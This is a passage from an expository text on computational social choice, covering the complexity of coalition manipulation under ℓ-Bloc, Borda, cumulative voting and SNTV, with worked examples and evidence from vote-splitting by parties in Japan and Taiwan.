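ℓ-Bloc belongs to a larger family, the scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points to each position in a voter's ranking. Under the Borda rule with four candidates, the positions are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A voter then cannot avoid giving points to candidates she wants to lose. Suppose a, b, c and d have 8, 7, 6 and 3 points from the outside voters, there are two seats, and a manipulator who loses all ties wants b and c. Only one ballot works, with c first, b second, d third and a last. It gives b and c nine points each, against eight for a. If she ranks b above c, then c reaches only eight and ties with a. If she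 ranks a third, a reaches nine.

The successful ballot gives the most points to the wanted candidate with the lowest score and ranks the unwanted candidates from weakest to strongest. Obraztsova and colleagues use this idea in a general method that tries every possible committee and every order of its members at the top of the ballot. Each time, it ranks the remaining candidates from the lowest outside score to the highest and checks the result. This takes about n · m^(k+2) steps, which is polynomial if the number of seats is fixed. For 0/1 utilities, Meir and colleagues found a polynomial method for every scoring rule and any number of seats. Obraztsova and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard when both the utilities and the number of seats are unrestricted.

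### Dividing a pool of points

Under cumulative voting, each voter has a pool of points to divide among the candidates as she likes. She may put them all on one candidate, which helps minorities win seats.

Suppose each voter has ten points to distribute, and three candidates whom a manipulator values at 0 hold the three seats with ten points each. Candidate x has five points, and y and z have six each. The manipulator values x at 10 and y and z at 7 each. She loses ties, so a candidate needs 11 points to win. If she gives x the six points it needs, she has four left, too few to elect anyone else. If she gives y and z five points each, she elects both, which is worth 14 to her.

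This is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with different weights and values to get the highest total value within a weight limit. Meir and colleagues show how to turn any knapsack problem into an election of this kind. If the limit is b, every voter gets b points to distribute, and an item of weight w becomes a candidate who has b − w + 1 points from voters outside the coalition. The rivals have b points each, so the candidate needs exactly w more to win. Knapsack is NP-complete, and so is manipulation under cumulative voting.

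With ten points the problem is easy, because the manipulator can make a table of the best value she can get with one point, two points and so on up to ten. The hard cases arise only with enormous pools of points. A 30-digit number fits on one line, but a table with a column for every number up to it would be too large to compute. Meir and colleagues note that manipulation takes polynomial time if the size of the pool is at most a fixed power of the size of the rest of the input.

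Finding the right ballots also takes polynomial time, whatever the size of the pool, when the manipulator's utilities are 0 and 1. She then values all the candidates she wants equally, so she should help those who need the fewest points. To check whether she can get t of them elected, she works out which score they must all beat and adds up the points they lack.

The same method works for a coalition whose members want the same candidates, because they can pool their points. Suppose 13 outside voters with five points each give a 20 points, b 15, c 12, d 10 and e 8. There are three seats, ties go against the coalition, and its three members want d and e. For both to win seats, they must each beat b's 15 points, which takes six more points for d and eight for e. The coalition has 15 points, so it succeeds. Two members would have ten points and could elect only one of the two. Members whose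 votes have different weights can also pool their points.

Some earlier work had considered coalitions, although Bredereck and colleagues wrote that they knew of none. Meir and colleagues had pointed out in 2008 that coalitions can pool their points, and Aziz and colleagues had studied groups of voters under several approval rules. The members of those coalitions all shared the same aim. Coalitions whose members value the candidates differently seem to have been new.

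### The knapsack in an SNTV election

Bredereck and colleagues studied ℓ-Bloc because it is simple and apparently common. Poland's Board of Research Excellence was elected using a variant of it. Under the utilitarian and candidate-wise values, the coalition has a single value for each candidate, but it must still decide how to divide its ballots among the candidates.

Consider an SNTV election with three seats, 32 outside voters and a coalition of five members, who lose ties.

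| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside votes | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Value to the coalition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Votes needed to reach 7 | – | – | – | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Without the coalition, a, b and c win. A candidate needs seven votes to take a seat from b or c. The coalition could give all five of its votes to f, its favourite, and get a value of 6. Giving two votes to d and three to e is better, because together they are worth 7.

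Simple shortcuts don't always find the best plan. Picking the most valuable candidate first leads to f, which is not the best choice here. Picking the candidate with the most value per vote leads to d and then e, which is the best plan. But if the coalition had only four votes, this second shortcut would choose d, worth 3, and leave too few votes for e, even though electing e alone would be worth 4.

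The coalition cannot treat the election as a knapsack problem from the start, because the number of votes a candidate needs to win depends on which candidates the coalition helps. Bredereck and colleagues solve this by trying every combination of the lowest winning score and the weakest winner, meaning the winner with that score who comes last in the tie-breaking order.

Once these are fixed, candidates whose outside votes already put them ahead of the weakest winner are certain of seats. The coalition gives the weakest winner exactly enough votes to reach the chosen score. Every other candidate needs a fixed number of votes to finish ahead of the weakest winner. Candidates who need more than r votes cannot be elected, because each member can give a candidate only one point. The coalition then solves a knapsack problem with its remaining votes, choosing exactly as many candidates as there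 are open seats.

In the example, losing ties means that the tie-breaking order is a, b, c, d, e, f, from the least to the most valuable. These are five of the combinations:

| Lowest winning score | Weakest winner | Coalition votes for the weakest winner | Certain winners | Best choice for the open seat | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | c | 0 | a, b | no seat open | 0 |
| 6 | b | 0 | a | f, for 5 votes | 6 |
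| 7 | d | 2 | a | b, for 1 vote | 3 |
| 7 | e | 3 | a | d, for 2 votes | 7 |
| 7 | f | 5 | a | no votes left | impossible |

No other combination gives more than 4, so the coalition elects a, d and e.

The members must also cast the votes they do not need. They can safely give these to candidates who are certain to win, candidates too weak to win, or the candidates they have chosen. They can also give votes to a rival, as long as that rival stays short of a seat. If they still cannot place all their votes, the combination is impossible.

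Spare approvals are a problem when each ballot must name more candidates than there are seats. Suppose there is one seat, every voter must approve two candidates, and x, y and z each have four points from voters outside the coalition. A coalition of two voters wants x to win. If both approve x and y, then x and y tie on six points. If one approves x and y and the other approves x and z, then x wins with six points, and y and z have five each.

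Bredereck and colleagues give the running time as O(k²m²(n + r)). But they also count O(k²mr) steps for each knapsack and up to m(n + r) combinations, which gives O(k²m²r(n + r)), larger by a factor of r. Both bounds are polynomial.

Knapsack is NP-complete in general but easy here because the number of votes each candidate needs is small relative to the input. Giving a candidate 1,000 votes takes a coalition of at least 1,000 people, and their ballots are part of the input. This would change if votes had different weights, because electing both d and e could then require splitting the coalition into two groups of equal weight, the NP-complete problem from the veto example.

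### When everyone can cast the same ballot

In the SNTV example, the members have to cast different ballots. If all five cast the same ballot, the best they can do is elect f. Bredereck and colleagues show with an exchange argument that identical ballots are always enough under Bloc if the coalition uses the utilitarian or candidate-wise value.

Suppose some set of ballots elects committee W, and one coalition member has left out a winner. She has used fewer than k of her k approvals on W, so she must have approved at least one loser. If she moves that approval to the missing winner, a winner's score rises and a loser's falls, so W still wins. The members can repeat this until they all approve exactly the candidates in W. Under SNTV the argument fails because a member has only one point and cannot support three winners.

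The argument also works for approval voting, since a member can drop the losers from her ballot and add the missing winners. So if the outside scores are the same, a coalition can elect the same committees under approval voting as under Bloc.

The search is much simpler if all the coalition's ballots are identical. Every candidate in W then gets r more points, and nobody else gets any. The coalition tries each candidate in turn as the strongest loser, meaning the losing candidate with the most outside points. Every candidate with more outside points than the strongest loser wins a seat. The coalition fills the other seats with the most valuable candidates who would overtake the strongest loser if they got r more points.

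In the Bloc example from the last section, the outside voters gave o1 three points, o2 two and m2 one. The coalition had two members, and there were two seats to fill. If o2 is the strongest loser, o1 wins one seat. If the coalition loses ties, only m2 can beat o2, by three points to two. If it wins ties, b1, m1 and b2 can also beat o2, and the utilitarian choice is b1. Bredereck and colleagues show that this method takes O(m(m + r + n)) steps.

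### Looking after the least satisfied member

Under the egalitarian value, finding the right ballots is NP-hard. The last section used a translation from Set Cover to show that picking the best committee from a tie is hard. Bredereck and colleagues show that the same choice can arise without a tie.

In that translation, four tied candidates, a, b, c and d, competed for two seats, and each of six members wanted at least one winner she liked. Suppose the coalition votes in an SNTV election in which the outside voters have given those four candidates eight points each and four other candidates none. If one member votes for b and another for c, those two win with nine points each. The remaining four members vote for the candidates with no points, who could not win even with all six votes. The coalition can elect any other pair from a, b, c and d in the same way. It therefore knows how to vote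 once it has chosen a pair, but it still has to find a pair in which every member likes at least one candidate.

In the general construction, each pending candidate has r + 2 points, each confirmed candidate has at least 2r + 3, and the others have at most one. The coalition can therefore decide only which pending candidates win. If it has too few approvals to fill the open seats, Bredereck and colleagues add coalition members who are content with any committee.

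Because no tie occurs, the problem is NP-hard for every ℓ, however ties are broken. A pessimistic coalition could quickly work out the worst result of a given tie, but choosing its ballots is still NP-hard. The parameterized hardness results for ties also carry over. The problem is W[2]-hard with respect to k, even with 0/1 utilities, and W[1]-hard with respect to r + k.

Finding the right ballots is easier for small coalitions with simple utilities. Bredereck and colleagues adapt the integer program they used for ties, which grouped candidates by type. Two candidates of the same type are now interchangeable only if they also need the same number of points to win, so the groups are smaller.

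With a fixed tie-breaking order, the method again tries each combination of lowest winning score and weakest winner, but solves an integer program instead of a knapsack problem. The program maximizes the utility of the least satisfied coalition member, while requiring that the chosen candidates fill the seats, that the coalition has enough points to elect them, and that it can cast its spare points without changing the result.

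With optimistic or pessimistic tie-breaking, no order identifies the weakest winner, so the method tries every combination of the lowest winning score, how many candidates the coalition raises above it, and how many finish exactly on it. For a pessimistic coalition, the program must also find the worst way to break the tie for each member.

As with ties, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of coalition members plus the number of different utility values. With a fixed tie-breaking order and two members who use only the values 0 and 1, candidates fall into at most 24 groups, because there are four types, three possible shortfalls (0, 1 or 2 points) and two positions in the order (before or after the weakest winner). With ten such members, there could be more than 22,000 groups. The guaranteed running time grows very fast with the number of groups, so the guarantee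 is useful only for very small coalitions.

The table summarises the results for ℓ-Bloc and cumulative voting.

| Rule | Who manipulates | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ-Bloc | one voter | highest utility | polynomial |
| Cumulative voting | one voter | highest utility | NP-complete, but polynomial for small pools |
| Cumulative voting | one voter, or a coalition with a shared aim | highest 0/1 utility | polynomial |
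| ℓ-Bloc | a coalition | highest utilitarian or candidate-wise value | polynomial |
| ℓ-Bloc | a coalition | highest egalitarian value | NP-hard; fixed-parameter tractable for few members with few utility values |

The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* reverses the ℓ-Bloc results for coalitions. It describes the problem as hard in all the variants that Bredereck and colleagues studied and as tractable in an egalitarian version. The table of results by Bredereck and colleagues lists polynomial-time algorithms for the utilitarian and candidate-wise values and NP-hardness for the egalitarian one.

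The conclusion of Bredereck and colleagues' paper mistakenly refers to "few candidates", where the theorem is about few coalition members. Having few candidates does also make the problem easier, because the coalition can test every possible committee. With a fixed tie-breaking order, it can test whether it can elect a particular committee by giving that committee's members utility 1 and all other candidates 0, then running the utilitarian method. With ten candidates, there are at most 252 committees of a given size to test.

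### Other rules

Under rules other than ℓ-Bloc, finding the right ballots can be computationally hard even for a coalition that agrees completely on its aim. Davies and colleagues proved in 2011 that, with one seat, the Borda rule is NP-hard to manipulate for a coalition of two that wants to elect a given candidate. A single voter with the same aim can find her ballot quickly. Two voters have a harder task because they must coordinate their rankings to keep each rival's total low enough for their candidate to win. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) surveys the few known rules under which the winner is easy to compute but manipulation by a coalition of fixed size is NP-hard.

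Under satisfaction approval voting, one or two voters can quickly find out whether they can elect exactly the committee they want. Aziz and colleagues adapted the Borda proof to show that the problem is NP-hard when the coalition can be any size. Their proof needs both the coalition and the committee to grow, and they left open the cases where either stays small. Even one voter with general utilities cannot find her best ballot in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Each candidate she adds to her ballot reduces the score she gives the others, so she can't judge candidates one at a time.

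Under proportional approval voting, computing the winners is already NP-hard. Aziz and colleagues show that even without manipulators, it is hard to decide whether a given candidate wins. This may hinder manipulators, but it also makes the election result harder to determine.

Reweighted approval voting avoids this drawback. The organiser can compute the winners quickly by filling one seat at a time, but it is NP-hard for a single voter to work out whether she can get a particular candidate elected. Aziz and colleagues prove this by translating a logic problem into an election. In the early rounds, a candidate who stands for "true" competes with one who stands for "false", and the manipulator's approvals decide which of them wins. Her favourite wins a seat only if her choices satisfy every condition of the logic problem. Aziz and colleagues consider this hardness an advantage of the rule.

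Yang proves that, under several approval rules, it is NP-hard for a coalition to find ballots from which every member gains, and notes that the proofs can be adapted to coalitions with utilities.

### What the hardness results protect against

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that the difficulty of computing a manipulation would protect elections. Under ℓ-Bloc, it protects only against coalitions that want the best result for their least satisfied member, not against those that maximise the sum of their members' utilities.

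Even those coalitions can often find the right ballots when there are few seats. With thirty candidates and three seats, there are 4,060 possible committees, few enough for a coalition to test each one quickly with the utilitarian method. W[2]-hardness still rules out a method that stays fast as the number of candidates grows.

A coalition can benefit without finding the best plan. It can quickly find the highest candidate-wise value, and it can guarantee every member at least that much, because the candidate-wise value never exceeds the egalitarian one. The least satisfied member never gets more than the average, so the best egalitarian value is at most the highest utilitarian value divided by the coalition's size r. In the earlier example where two members could elect any pair of pieces, these limits are 6 and 10, and the best egalitarian value is 8. In the Set Cover example, every pair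 has a candidate-wise value of 0 and the highest sum is 7 for six members, so the limits leave open whether every member can get a winner she likes, which is the question that makes the problem hard.

The coalition might also settle for any plan that improves on sincere voting. A proof that the best plan is hard to find does not show that such a plan is hard to find.

Researchers disagree about how much worst-case results matter. In 2008 Meir and colleagues called the evidence that manipulation is usually easy "highly inconclusive" and defended the worst case as a benchmark for comparing rules. The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* gives worst-case results less weight, reporting that manipulators can often find successful ballots easily on average and in many real elections, even under rules where the problem is NP-hard. Its evidence comes mainly from single-winner elections,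 so it does not settle how often an egalitarian coalition would face a hard case.

An organiser who has counted most of the ballots in an ℓ-Bloc election can also use the utilitarian method to find out whether it is safe to stop counting. The organiser treats the remaining voters as a coalition that gives utility 1 to every candidate outside the current committee and 0 to those in it, and checks whether their ballots could still elect anyone new.

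## How many seats can a coalition win or change?

Some coalitions care only about how many seats they win or change. A party may want as many seats as possible, whichever of its candidates fill them, and dissatisfied voters may want to replace as many of the current winners as they can. Both aims fit the 0/1 utilities of earlier sections, so under ℓ-Bloc the utilitarian method finds the best ballots for either group if the group knows the other ballots. Because these aims only involve counting seats, a coalition that doesn't know the other ballots can still work out how many seats it is sure of.

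### Dividing votes under SNTV

Suppose r coalition members want to elect new candidates, who get no votes from anyone else. Rank the rivals by their votes, from most to fewest, and let s(i) be the votes of the rival in position i. If the coalition takes j of the k seats, only k − j remain, so the rival in position k − j + 1 has to lose. Each of the coalition's j candidates needs more votes than that rival. A coalition that loses ties can therefore win j seats when

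r ≥ j · (s(k − j + 1) + 1).

For example, suppose 100 voters fill five seats. Sixty of them have given six rivals 16, 13, 11, 9, 7 and 4 votes, and the coalition has the other 40.

| Seats wanted | Rival to beat | Votes for each candidate | Votes needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fifth, with 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | fourth, with 9 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | third, with 11 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | second, with 13 | 14 | 56 |
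| 5 | first, with 16 | 17 | 85 |

The coalition can win three seats. Each further seat takes more votes than the one before, because the coalition has to beat a stronger rival and give all its candidates the higher number of votes.

The number of seats a coalition wins also depends on how it divides its votes. If all 40 members vote for their favourite candidate, they win one seat. If they spread their votes evenly over five candidates, each gets eight, and the coalition still wins only one seat because four rivals finish ahead of them.

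This coalition did well because its opponents divided their votes badly. Suppose the 60 others had divided theirs as cleverly as possible. To keep the coalition from a jth seat, they need k − j + 1 candidates who each have at least as many votes as the coalition's weakest candidate. Their best plan is to share n votes equally among exactly that many candidates, while the coalition shares its r votes equally among j. The coalition is sure of j seats if

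r / j > n / (k − j + 1).

Multiplying out gives r(k − j + 1) > jn. Adding jr to both sides gives r(k + 1) > j(n + r), so the coalition's share of all the votes has to satisfy

r / (n + r) > j / (k + 1).

With five seats, the thresholds are one sixth of the votes for one seat, a third for two, a half for three, two thirds for four and five sixths for all five, so a coalition with 40 per cent is sure of two. Because votes do not always divide evenly, a coalition barely above a threshold can still be a vote short, but this matters only in small electorates.

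For a single candidate, the threshold is the total vote divided by k + 1. In *Adaptive parties*, a study of Japanese elections, Baker and Scheiner (2004) call this number a quota and point out that most winning candidates there got less than a full quota. A quota guarantees a seat against any opposition, but candidates can win with less because real opponents rarely divide their votes perfectly.

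### The same voters under Bloc

Under Bloc, each of the 100 voters approves five candidates. If the 60 voters outside the coalition all approve the same five, each of the five gets 60 points. The coalition can give no candidate more than 40, so it wins no seats. If the 60 instead split into three groups of 20 that approve separate sets of five, their candidates get 20 points each. The coalition's five candidates get 40 each and win every seat.

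Under Bloc, a coalition does not need to plan how to divide its votes, because its members can all cast the same ballot. Any majority can win every seat, so a minority can never guarantee itself one.

Rules that give each voter more than one vote but fewer than k fall in between. Suppose each voter has three votes and there are five seats. A coalition that wants one seat can give its candidate r points. Its opponents have 3n points, which gives five candidates 3n/5 each if split evenly. The coalition wins its seat if r is greater than 3n/5, that is, if it has more than three eighths of the voters. The same reasoning gives the other thresholds in the table, which are the shares of voters a coalition must exceed to be sure of each number of seats.

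| Seats | SNTV | Two votes each | Three votes each | Bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 71.4% | 62.5% | 50% |

A coalition of 40 per cent is sure of two seats if each voter has one or two votes, one seat if each has three, and none under Bloc. Extra votes help the larger side because a voter can give each candidate only one point. A small group with few candidates has no use for the extra votes, while a majority can use them to support a full list.

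### Replacing the current winners

When voters rank all the candidates and lower positions earn fewer points, a coalition can hurt a rival by ranking them low as well as help a candidate it supports. Guo and colleagues study the maximum displacement, which is the largest number of current winners that a coalition can replace under these rules. The current winners are the k candidates who would win if only the voters outside the coalition voted, and the coalition must succeed however ties are broken.

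In an example election for three seats under the Borda rule, each ballot ranks six candidates and gives them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Six outside voters have given a 22 points, b 20, c 17, d 13, e 11 and f 7. The current winners are a, b and c, and a coalition of two voters wants to know whether it can replace two of them.

The coalition should try to lift the two strongest losers, d and e, above the two weakest winners, b and c. It looks for a cutoff score B such that d and e both finish with at least B points and b and c with at most B − 1. This replaces at least two winners, whatever happens to a and f. If b or c keeps a seat, d and e must also have seats because they have more points. If neither keeps a seat, then b and c are the two winners replaced.

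On each ballot, the coalition puts d and e in the top two positions and b and c in the bottom two. The order of the other candidates does not affect the test. Raising the losers uses only the high scores, and holding down the winners uses only the low ones, so the coalition can check the two tasks separately.

The coalition's two ballots give d and e two fives and two fours to share, so either candidate can get at most 10 points and together they get 18. The coalition checks that the larger of their two needs is at most 10 points and that the needs add up to at most 18. Candidates b and c share two ones and two zeros, so one of them can get nothing, but together they get 2 points. The coalition works out how many points each can gain without reaching the cutoff, then checks that the smaller number is at least 0 and the sum is at least 2.

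| Cutoff B | Points e and d need | Running totals (at most 10, 18) | Points b and c can absorb | Running totals (at least 0, 2) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9, 7 | 9, 16 | b already has 20 | – | no |
| 21 | 10, 8 | 10, 18 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | yes |
| 22 | 11, 9 | 11, 20 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | no |

Only a cutoff of 21 works. If both members submit the ranking e, d, f, a, c, b, then a finishes with 26 points, d and e with 21, b with 20, c with 19 and f with 13. The new committee is {a, d, e}. The coalition cannot replace all three winners, because f can reach at most 17 points and a already has 22 from the other voters.

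A higher cutoff makes it harder to lift the losers and easier to hold down the winners. The coalition can therefore use binary search to find the highest cutoff that the losers can reach and the lowest one that the winners can stay under. Guo and colleagues also use binary search to find the largest possible j, and the whole procedure takes about k(log k)² log(rm) steps.

### Points that come in steps

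The running totals are calculated as if the coalition could divide its points freely, but each ballot gives points in fixed amounts. Guo and colleagues add a condition for rules with equally spaced scores. Suppose each of three ballots gives 8, 5 and 2 points to the same three candidates, in any order. The scores are 3 points apart, so each candidate's total is a multiple of 3 from 6 to 24.

Now suppose the three candidates need 16, 15 and 14 points. The running totals of 16, 31 and 45 are within the 24, 39 and 45 that the ballots supply, but no candidate can receive exactly 16 or 14 points. The coalition has to round these up to 18 and 15, which raises the sum to 48, three more than it has. The congruence condition requires every candidate's total to leave the same remainder when divided by the step. For points that winners can absorb, the coalition rounds down. Under the Borda rule the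 step is 1, so the condition has no effect.

The method covers the Borda rule, ℓ-Bloc and other rules with equal steps, but not rules with scores such as 8, 5 and 4. It also needs a fixed number of seats. For unequal steps, Guo and colleagues give only conditions that a successful plan must meet and leave the full problem open.

They state that with equal steps, a plan exists exactly when the numbers meet both the running-total conditions and the congruence condition. This is right for ℓ-Bloc, because each approval is worth the same and the members can distribute their points freely, up to r for each candidate. For the Borda rule the claim is too strong, as a small election shows.

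Two outside voters have given a, b and c 7, 6 and 5 points and d, e and f 4 points each. There are three seats, and a single manipulator, whose ballot gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, wants to replace all three winners. With a cutoff of 8, each loser needs 4 more points. The running totals of these needs are 4, 8 and 12, which are within the ballot's top running totals of 5, 9 and 12. The winners can gain 0, 1 and 2 points and stay below the cutoff, which matches the ballot's three lowest scores. Both tests therefore pass, but the ballot has only one score of 4. The manipulator has to give the losers 5, 4 and 3, and the one with 3 finishes on 7 points, tied with a, b and c. No other cutoff passes both tests, so she can be sure of replacing only two winners.

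The problem is harder for a coalition of two. Davies and colleagues prove that manipulating the Borda rule is NP-hard for two voters by reducing from the problem of deciding whether two rankings can give every candidate a prescribed number of points. A quick comparison of running totals therefore cannot always settle that question unless P equals NP. If no cutoff passes the running-total tests, the coalition still cannot replace that many winners. If one does pass, the coalition still has to find ballots that work.

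Guo and colleagues compared their method with an exhaustive search in 1,200 random elections with at most seven candidates and two manipulators, and the two gave the same answer every time. Cases like the one above, where the needs use up the supply exactly, may be too rare to appear in such a sample. A coalition with hundreds of ballots can combine scores in many more ways, so the method probably overstates its power only slightly.

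### How displacement grows with the coalition

Guo and colleagues tested larger coalitions in simulated Borda elections with 1,000 outside voters, 500 candidates and 250 seats. They drew the rankings from the Mallows model, which randomly alters a shared reference ranking. The number of winners a coalition could replace rose roughly in proportion to its size. How closely the outside voters agreed made little difference until their rankings were almost random, when coalitions became much stronger. With completely random rankings, a growing coalition soon reached the maximum of 250 replaced winners. Random rankings leave the candidates' scores close together, so a few points are enough to change who wins a seat.

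They also applied the Borda rule to rankings from Irish elections, Glasgow council elections and a survey in which 5,000 people ranked types of sushi. With at most ten seats and coalitions of up to a fifth of the voters, displacement grew more slowly than the coalition did. The sushi rankings were the easiest to manipulate, and the political ones were noticeably harder.

Simple methods replaced far fewer winners than the method of Guo and colleagues. In elections with 400 candidates and 200 seats, repeatedly promoting the strongest remaining loser replaced fewer than ten winners, even when the coalition was nearly 40 per cent as large as the outside electorate. Solving a version of the problem with divisible ballots and then rounding the result replaced about 40, roughly half the number that Guo and colleagues computed. Their method is also fast, taking less than 28 seconds on an election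 with a billion candidates.

### When replacing more winners is worse

A coalition that cares which candidates win may not want to replace as many winners as possible. In the example with two coalition members, suppose both value b at 6, c at 5, d at 4, e at 1, and a and f at 0. Sincere ballots elect {a, b, c}, which is worth 11 to each of them. The plan that replaces two winners removes b and c, the two candidates they like best, and elects {a, d, e}, which is worth only 5 to each.

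They could do better by replacing only a. If both submit the ranking d, c, b, e, f, a, then b finishes with 26 points, c with 25, d with 23 and a with 22. The committee {b, c, d} is worth 15 to each coalition member. The displacement method would not produce this plan, because it always replaces the weakest winners and a is the strongest.

The number of replaced winners is also poor evidence of manipulation. Guo and colleagues compare the result with what the voters outside the coalition would have chosen on their own, so a coalition can replace winners by voting sincerely if its members prefer other candidates. The measure suits an organiser who wants to know how much a group of a given size could change the result, and voters who want new people in office, whoever they are.

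Parties have a better reason to count seats, since more seats usually mean more power and party leaders often see their candidates as close substitutes. Parties in Japan and Taiwan have had decades of practice in dividing their votes under SNTV.

### Japan

Japan used SNTV for its lower house from 1947 to 1993. According to the ACE Project, 129 districts of one to six seats elected 511 members near the end of that period. To win a majority, a party needed about two seats per district, so it had to run several candidates against one another. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governed for most of the period, usually ran two to five candidates per district.

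The party aimed for a majority and had to get the SNTV calculation right in every district. Baker and Scheiner describe three ways to get it wrong. A party can nominate too many candidates and spread its votes too thinly, nominate too few and waste votes on them, or nominate the right number but let one candidate take too large a share of the votes.

To solve the third problem, the parties had to steer their voters. *Electoral Adaptation in Japan* attributes the division of votes to a strategy of relying on social groups that were easy to mobilise and monitor. But the candidates had their own interests. The ACE Project explains that an LDP candidate a few votes short of a seat could win them more easily from a fellow LDP candidate than from an opposition party. Baker and Scheiner cite considerable evidence that the LDP was not very good at controlling how its votes were divided, so they measured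 its strategy by the number of candidates it nominated.

They modelled nominations in eleven elections and concluded that parties were less capable strategists than earlier research had claimed. This was partly because of factions, and partly because a party has to settle its nominations before it knows how its own and its rivals' votes will be distributed. The table at the start of this section is based on full knowledge of s(1), s(2) and the rest, but Japanese parties had to guess them, largely from the previous election.

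Scholars still dispute whether the rule helped the LDP. Katsumata (2020), in *Party Competition under the Single Non-transferable Vote System*, describes some studies that credit SNTV with keeping the party's majority for most of the period from 1955 to 1993, and others that consider the rule a disadvantage for large parties. The thresholds are consistent with both views, because a large party has more votes to divide and more ways to divide them badly, but it gains when its opponents divide theirs badly.

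Japan's upper house still uses SNTV in its larger districts. *Running Multiple Candidates, Dividing the Vote Under the Single Nontransferable Vote System* (Fujimura, 2017) gives vote counts for each kind of error. The Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) was then the LDP's main rival.

| District and year | Seats | Party's votes, by candidate | Seats won | Seats its votes could have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
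| Tokyo 1998 | 4 | LDP: 620,536 and 449,304 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo 2001 | 4 | LDP: 1,407,437 | 1 | 2 |
| Chiba 2010 | 3 | DPJ: 535,632 and 463,648 | 1 | 2 |

In Chiba, the DPJ's weaker candidate lost the last seat by 12,611 votes to a candidate with 476,259. Two DPJ candidates with 476,260 votes each would both have beaten him, which would have taken 952,520 votes. The DPJ had 999,280 votes, 46,760 more than it needed, but too many of its votes went to its stronger candidate, who was already safe.

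These calculations assume that a party's total vote stays the same when it withdraws or adds a candidate. As Fujimura notes, a party loses some personal votes when a candidate stands down, so the LDP could not have counted on all 1,069,840 of its Tokyo votes in 1998 if it had run only one candidate.

The two Tokyo results are connected. The LDP nominated too many candidates in four districts in 1998, responded by running fewer in 2001, and then nominated too few in five districts. Fujimura attributes part of the difficulty to a disagreement within the party. The central leadership wants a majority in the chamber, so it wants two candidates in districts where two could win. The local branch would often rather run one and be sure of a seat than risk losing both. No single party held a majority in the upper house from July 1989 to July 2016.

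### Taiwan

Taiwan's parties asked supporters to follow simple rules that would split them evenly among their candidates, such as voting by birthday, or men voting for one candidate and women for another. A voter who follows such a rule may have to pass over her favorite candidate, so the party's voters are a manipulating coalition to the extent that they comply.

王 (2008), in *SNTV的政黨失誤類型之探討、測量與運用*, counted how often this worked in the five legislative elections from 1992 to 2004. The study covers the two largest parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in districts with at least two seats. For each party and district, 王 applied the SNTV condition to the results, holding all other candidates' votes fixed, to work out how many seats the party could have won by dividing its total vote equally. If the party won fewer seats than that, 王 recorded an error.

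| Error | KMT contests | KMT seats lost | DPP contests | DPP seats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many candidates | 28 | 39 | 12 | 16 |
| Too few candidates | 9 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Right number, unequal votes | 26 | 29 | 25 | 32 |
| Too few candidates and unequal votes | 6 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 69 | 92 | 55 | 75 |

The KMT made errors in 69 of its 118 contests and the DPP in 55 of its 119. By a stricter count, the KMT nominated exactly the right number of candidates and elected all of them in 28 contests, and the DPP did so in 45. In the remaining contests, a party ran more candidates than it could elect but lost no seats as a result. The two parties' totals of lost seats cannot be added to give 167 lost seats overall, because each calculation assumes that the other party's votes stay the same, and both parties could have missed the same seat.

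Some of the losses were large. In the second Taipei district in 2004, the KMT had enough votes for five seats but nominated four candidates and won three seats. In Taichung County in 2001, the DPP had enough votes for six seats but nominated five candidates and won four. In Chiayi County in 2004, the KMT could have won two seats but nominated three candidates and won one.

In Nantou County in 2001, the KMT and the DPP both made mistakes. According to a report published by Scoop, the KMT got 37.5 per cent of the votes and one seat, while the DPP got 35.1 per cent and two seats. Most of the KMT's votes went to a popular former mayor, Wu Dun-yi, leaving the party's other candidate with too few to win. The DPP divided its votes well but nominated only two candidates, although by 王's calculation it had enough votes for three seats.

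Larger districts were much harder to manage. In districts with ten or more seats, the KMT made an error in all 20 of its contests and the DPP in 19 of 20. With ten seats, the vote shares that guarantee successive seats are only about nine percentage points apart, compared with 25 points with three seats. A party therefore has to predict its vote more accurately to nominate the right number of candidates, and then balance its votes across more of them.

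Even so, both parties usually won a larger share of seats than of votes. In 1998 the KMT won 53.6 per cent of the district seats with 46.1 per cent of the votes, and in 2001 the DPP won 41.1 per cent of the seats with 33.8 per cent of the votes. 王 attributes this advantage partly to the other large party's errors but mainly to the smaller parties and independents, who behaved like one badly organised party that always ran too many candidates. In 1995, candidates outside the three largest parties won 3.3 per cent of the seats with 9.2 per cent of the votes.

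The KMT's share of the vote fell from 52.5 per cent in 1992 to 28.3 per cent in 2001, when the new People First Party took 18.4 per cent. *Strategies, Institutions, and Outcomes Under SNTV in Taiwan, 1992–2004* (2016) tested explanations for the DPP's rise district by district and found that party fragmentation and the changes it brought to electoral competition had a direct effect. The DPP also did better than the KMT on all four of 王's measures of electoral skill, including how accurate its nominations were and how far its error rate fell from one election to the next.

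## Can a coalition insist that every member gains?

A coalition that maximises its members' total utility, or the utility of its least satisfied member, may still leave a member worse off than sincere voting would have. Its members could instead agree to manipulate only if all of them gain. Sometimes no manipulation meets this condition, as in the earlier SNTV election, where sincere ballots already gave one of the two members the best committee the coalition could achieve. The four seniors on the jury, however, can all gain.

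A rule is strategyproof if no voter acting alone can gain from an insincere ballot. It is group strategyproof if no coalition can change its ballots so that every member gains. A single voter counts as a coalition of one, so every group strategyproof rule is also strategyproof. But several voters acting together may still be able to manipulate a strategyproof rule.

### Approval voting, alone and in company

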